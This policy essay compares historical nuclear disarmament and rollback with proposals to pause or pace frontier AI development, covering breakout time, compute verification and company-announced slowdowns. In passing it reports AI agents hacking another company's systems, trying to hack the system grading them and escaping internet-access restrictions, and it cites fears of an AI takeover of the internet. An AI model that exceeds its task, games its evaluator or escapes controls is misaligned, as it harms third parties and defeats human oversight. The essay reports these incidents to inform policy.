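When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. All three also had shorter-range weapons, which Russia had removed by mid-1992. Ukraine's stockpile was the third largest in the world, after those of Russia and the United States. But Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles without modifying them.

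Högklint (2025) argues in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* that Ukraine could have turned the warheads into its own arsenal. Doing so would have been expensive and dangerous. Ukraine wanted recognition as an independent democracy and badly needed loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and American and European officials warned that keeping the weapons would put both at risk. Russia would probably also have tried to stop Ukrainian engineers from working on the warheads.

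Ukraine asked for a binding American guarantee, and the United States refused. Instead, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine "assurances" that they would respect its independence and borders, not use force or economic coercion against it, and not attack it with nuclear weapons. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances. Ukraine also got fuel for its power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and American money to help dismantle the missiles. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

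Russia broke the memorandum's central promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It could use its veto to block any action by the Security Council. After the 2022 invasion, the United States and Britain went beyond what the memorandum required by sending Ukraine large quantities of arms, but they did not send troops. Högklint concludes that such assurances do not make a country safe, and that other governments will now see much more risk in giving up nuclear weapons.

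### Libya gave up equipment it had barely used

Libya was much further from a bomb than Ukraine had been. By 2003 it had bought centrifuges, parts for many more and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It had assembled only small groups of centrifuges for testing and had not enriched any uranium. On 19 December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up the nuclear programme and Libya's chemical weapons. The following month American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and more left by ship in March.

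The invasion of Iraq probably contributed to Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program, as American officials claimed, but Libya had other reasons too. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, as American and British forces were preparing to invade, and Libya announced its decision six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had already offered to discuss its weapons in secret talks with American officials in 1999. It also wanted to escape the sanctions imposed over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, which had hurt its oil industry. In October 2003, during the talks, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so Gaddafi knew that they had found his supplier.

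Högklint leaves open whether the Iraq war prompted Libya's decision or only hastened a process that had already started. The second is more likely, given the talks in 1999. Libya also fits Mehta's theory well, because it faced sanctions and a believable threat of force and stood to gain a great deal by stopping. But because all three were present, the case can't show which of them were necessary to make Gaddafi stop.

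Gaddafi had hoped for security guarantees but got none. By 2005 Libyan officials said they felt cheated and humiliated, particularly by the claim that the Iraq war had frightened them into disarming. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya in 2004 and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, so Högklint is too harsh on Washington in writing that sanctions relief stalled.

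In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. One of his sons called it "a good lesson for anybody" that Western governments could not be trusted. North Korean officials said that Libya had been wrong to disarm, and Iran's leaders criticised Gaddafi for having done so. Libya gave both governments a better argument for what they were already doing. North Korea had left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and Iran had been enriching uranium for years.

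### Bombing has not ended Iran's programme

In 2015 Iran, under heavy sanctions, accepted a bargain of the kind Mehta recommends. It agreed to strict limits on enrichment and to closer inspection, and in return the United States and other powers lifted many of the sanctions. President Trump pulled out of the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. As in South Korea under Carter, a new president undid what an earlier one had offered, but Iran was already keeping its side of the agreement.

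New talks in 2025 failed, reportedly because the United States would not accept any enrichment in Iran. On 13 June Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military intervention, that campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the military leadership but did not make Iran capitulate. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum between Iran and the United States to 18 June.

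The memorandum left the nuclear question for later. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials who read out a draft said that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides missed their 17 August deadline for agreeing on the details. In November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported.

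The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, but it also left inspectors unable to check what remained. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's near-weapons-grade stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, is for the day the first attack began, and the agency can't say how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before that attack, but inspectors never made the visit planned for the next morning. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

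Iran has told the agency that it will not discuss resuming inspections while Trump threatens further attacks. It also says it intends to return to full inspection when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran denies wanting a bomb. It has not agreed to give up enrichment, and outsiders now know less about the programme than they did before the bombing began.

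### Do Ukraine and Libya prove that disarming is unwise?

Neither Ukraine nor Libya had a working nuclear deterrent to give up. Many people now say that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine, and that NATO would not have bombed a nuclear-armed Gaddafi. They may well be right, but Libya had crates of centrifuge parts and would have needed years and a good deal of luck to build a bomb. Its supplier had been exposed and Western intelligence was watching, so it might have been attacked long before 2011.

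Ukraine is the harder case because it had real warheads, a factory that built long-range missiles, and plenty of engineers who understood them. It gave up a chance of becoming a nuclear power, and the size of the effort to remove that chance suggests it was worth something. To become one, Ukraine would have had to take control of the weapons and learn to maintain them while its economy was collapsing, foreign loans were in doubt and Russia was next door. It might have had a deterrent by 2014, but the attempt might also have brought on its war with Russia twenty years earlier.

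The wider record is less bleak than these two cases suggest. Of the four states that gave up all their nuclear weapons, only Ukraine has since been invaded. Nobody has attacked South Africa or Kazakhstan. Belarus stayed close to Russia, which says it has again stationed nuclear weapons there since 2023.

None of this is likely to reassure a government now deciding whether to disarm. Ukraine received written promises and Libya was welcomed back by its former enemies, but both later came under attack from states that had taken part in those deals. Even a government that doubts Gaddafi was close to a bomb could conclude that it should ask for more than he got. But the United States refused Ukraine a binding guarantee even in 1994, when Russia was weak and the promise would have carried relatively little risk.

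## Do the conditions for nuclear rollback hold for advanced AI?

The nuclear record supports the case for halting AI only if the conditions that let states stop also apply to AI developers. Most of the states that stopped were well behind the leaders, and several had come to see little use for a bomb. Their governments knew what nuclear weapons did to cities, and their programmes depended on material that inspectors could weigh. Advanced AI differs on each of these points, though not always by as much as critics of the analogy think.

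### The leaders made cuts but could still rebuild

An AI pause would have to bind the leaders of the race, because they build the systems that people most fear.

The closest nuclear precedent is the cuts that the two superpowers made together. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the 1991 START treaty began deep cuts in long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. By 2025 the United States and Russia together had about 8,000 warheads, excluding retired ones, which was about a seventh of their total at the end of the Cold War. Because the two countries were bitter rivals, these cuts are the best evidence that the leaders of a race can reverse it.

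The United States and Russia cut their arsenals but kept their weapons laboratories, their designs and thousands of warheads in storage, some of which they could put back on missiles. They also had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other, so each could give up most of them and still be safe from attack. The equivalent in AI would be closing some data centres while keeping the best model. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty ready to replace it.

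Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to an AI pause, because the superpowers used tests to develop new weapon designs. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both then went more than thirty years without a test. But by the time they stopped, they had carried out more than 1,700 tests between them and had little left that they urgently needed to learn, whereas AI companies are still learning quickly.

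### AI is still valuable to its owners

Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist at a Washington research institute, writes in *Disarmament by Replacement* (2026) that states have often disarmed weapons they no longer needed but "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Usually a newer weapon had replaced the old one, as happened with cavalry, zeppelins and dreadnoughts. South Africa only partly fits this pattern, because political change, rather than a better weapon, had made its bombs no longer useful.

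AI has not lost its value, and unlike a bomb, it earns money for the companies that would have to stop. A Swedish bomb would have taken money from other weapons. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was winning the commercial race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

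One reply is that a superintelligence nobody could control would be worthless to its builder, however profitable today's systems are. That is probably right, but it gives the builder a reason to stop only if the builder believes the system would be uncontrollable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. Anthropic thinks AI can be built safely, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

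Leaders may continue developing AI even if they think the danger is very large. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company builds it first, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Roger Dearnaley uses roughly these figures to explain Anthropic's behaviour in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If every rival stopped too, and the extra time raised the chance to 90 per cent, stopping would be the better choice, but the company would have to trust its rivals to stop.

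### A halt would have to come before the disaster

Governments agreed to limits on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they signed the first test ban treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. If the worst fears about AI are right, an equivalent AI disaster might leave nobody alive to negotiate limits.

People have sometimes restricted a technology before it did any harm. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although the work had not injured anyone. Researchers waited until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, then resumed most of the work under safety rules. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army was known to have used them in battle. Many countries have outlawed cloning human beings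 without waiting for someone to try it.

These cases show that precaution can work, but it required fairly little sacrifice. The biologists gave up some months of research, and armies had plenty of other weapons. None of them had a large and growing business to protect. The nuclear arms cuts are a better example, since the superpowers made them to avoid a nuclear war that had never happened. However, they had already seen what one bomb could do to a city, so they only had to imagine the war.

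AI developers have had some warning too. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. He gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

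The incident helped persuade one of the industry's leaders but not President Donald Trump, who said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### What would be left after a halt

A hedging state, which deliberately keeps the ability to build a bomb, may have enrichment plants, a stock of uranium and trained engineers. An AI company that halted would keep its chips, staff and trained models. Each model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with the file can copy. Published research and the "open-weight" models that companies have already released for download would remain available to everyone.

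A paused AI company could be much closer to resuming its work than even a threshold state is to building a bomb. The company doesn't have to rebuild anything and can restart a training run from a saved copy of the model. This may make a pause easier to accept, just as keeping the ability to build a bomb seems to make nuclear rollback easier, but it also makes the pause easier to abandon.

One proposal from September 2026 would deal with latency by basing AI limits on breakout time, the time a party would need to reach the forbidden capability once it decided to cheat. It is modeled on the 2015 deal with Iran, which limited Iran's centrifuges, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and capped its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that these limits together lengthened the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least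 a year. That would give inspectors time to notice cheating and governments time to respond.

Applied to AI, the rule would ban any model that a skilled, well-funded team could bring to dangerous capabilities in less than two to three years. A model counts as dangerous here if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The limit has to be set well below that level because better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a team has covered 60 per cent of the distance to dangerous capabilities, and each further 10 per cent takes a fifth less time than the one before. If the first of these four steps takes 10 months, all four take about 30 months, but the last two take only 11 or 12. Moving the limit from 60 to 80 per cent therefore halves the remaining distance but cuts the breakout time by more than half.

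Uranium enrichment resembles AI development more than the proposal allows, because early progress greatly reduces the work that remains. Enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons, so Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium brought it much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the percentages. AI differs in that a capable model can help to design its successor, while enriched uranium does not help anyone design a better centrifuge.

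The proposal would also delete the weights of some of the best existing models, which would be the nearest thing in AI to dismantling a finished bomb. Deletion could not set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, because nobody can recall every copy of those. The proposal estimates that these models are 6 to 8 months behind the leading ones, and that the leading ones are one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. Together, these figures give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months at the present pace. Being confident of a breakout time of two to three years would therefore also require strict limits on chips.

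Chips are the most promising part of the comparison. Several countries can make centrifuge parts, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips also go out of date within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so a ban on new chips would gradually weaken a cheat's position. The difficulty is that, until their existing chips went out of date, AI companies would already have the hardware they needed to break an agreement, whereas Iran had no bombs when it made its deal.

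### How inspectors checked South Africa

When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA had to check whether the country had declared all its bomb material, including what it had made in secret. Inspectors compared the declared uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plant. They also measured material, interviewed staff and visited sites South Africa was not obliged to open. After de Klerk revealed the bombs in 1993, weapons specialists joined the inspectors to trace the uranium from each dismantled device.

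Their main tool was a kind of bookkeeping. Enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so whatever went into the plant should be in either the product or the waste. This gives the amount of product:

product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share)

In a hypothetical example, a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into bomb material that is 90 per cent uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.45 per cent uranium-235, the plant should have produced about 291 kilograms of bomb material. If the waste contains 0.50 per cent, it should have produced about 236 kilograms. A difference of a twentieth of a percentage point in the waste therefore changes the estimate by 55 kilograms, roughly the amount South Africa used in one bomb.

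The inspectors' early calculations for the real plant showed apparent discrepancies. After more work, the agency reported in 1993 that it was reasonable to consider the uranium-235 balance consistent with the feed, given the normal uncertainties in such data. It found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. The agency needed the full cooperation of a government that wanted to be believed, and it still could not prove that every kilogram was there.

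### Could inspectors do the same for compute?

The equivalent for compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) would begin with a count of chips. Inspectors could compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips they found in data centres, then compare the work those chips could have done with the work their owner reported.

Estimates of the computation performed would be uncertain too. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of full capacity, and about 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 45 per cent. The difference is roughly twice what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. An error of that size could hide useful research, though not a training run on the scale of today's largest.

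Past use of compute is harder to check than past uranium enrichment. Inspectors can find particles from enrichment years later, but for a past computation they have only the records that somebody chose to keep. The same chips can also be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers, so inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how the chips were used.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. Developers would need ways to prove what their hardware was doing without revealing secrets, and governments would need a basic inspection system that they could tighten quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent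 verification methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Much of that technology still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

Human evaluators are available sooner. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun working with such evaluators. They may be able to check whether a willing company keeps its promises, but they are much less useful for finding a data centre that a government has hidden.

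### Has any leading developer stopped?

No leading developer has given up building more capable AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted their work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September 2026, and that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. They endorsed slower progress, but the essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

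China limits how slow that pace can be. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese developers, and in November he said the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by his figures the democracies could get a year at most without China's agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which is a much smaller step than agreeing on a limit.

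OpenAI has come closest to stopping. It halted model development in July after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September after an internal model escaped restrictions on its internet access, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company said the September halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both halts were for repairs after accidents, and OpenAI always meant to resume development.

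In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, though not in response to an accident. The delay will last longer if the company has not met its safety standards by January, and it is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety work, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Embedded evaluators could settle that question, which outsiders can't easily answer.

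Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. He considers a case in which six more generations of models lead to extremely powerful AI. The waits would then add only 12 weeks in total.

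On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that they demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. A shared measure would give inspectors something definite to test, but they would need access to the model, and later training can make a model more useful without improving its score.

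The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a developer that could not show its safeguards were good enough would have to wait. But no other company has yet agreed to the limits, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".
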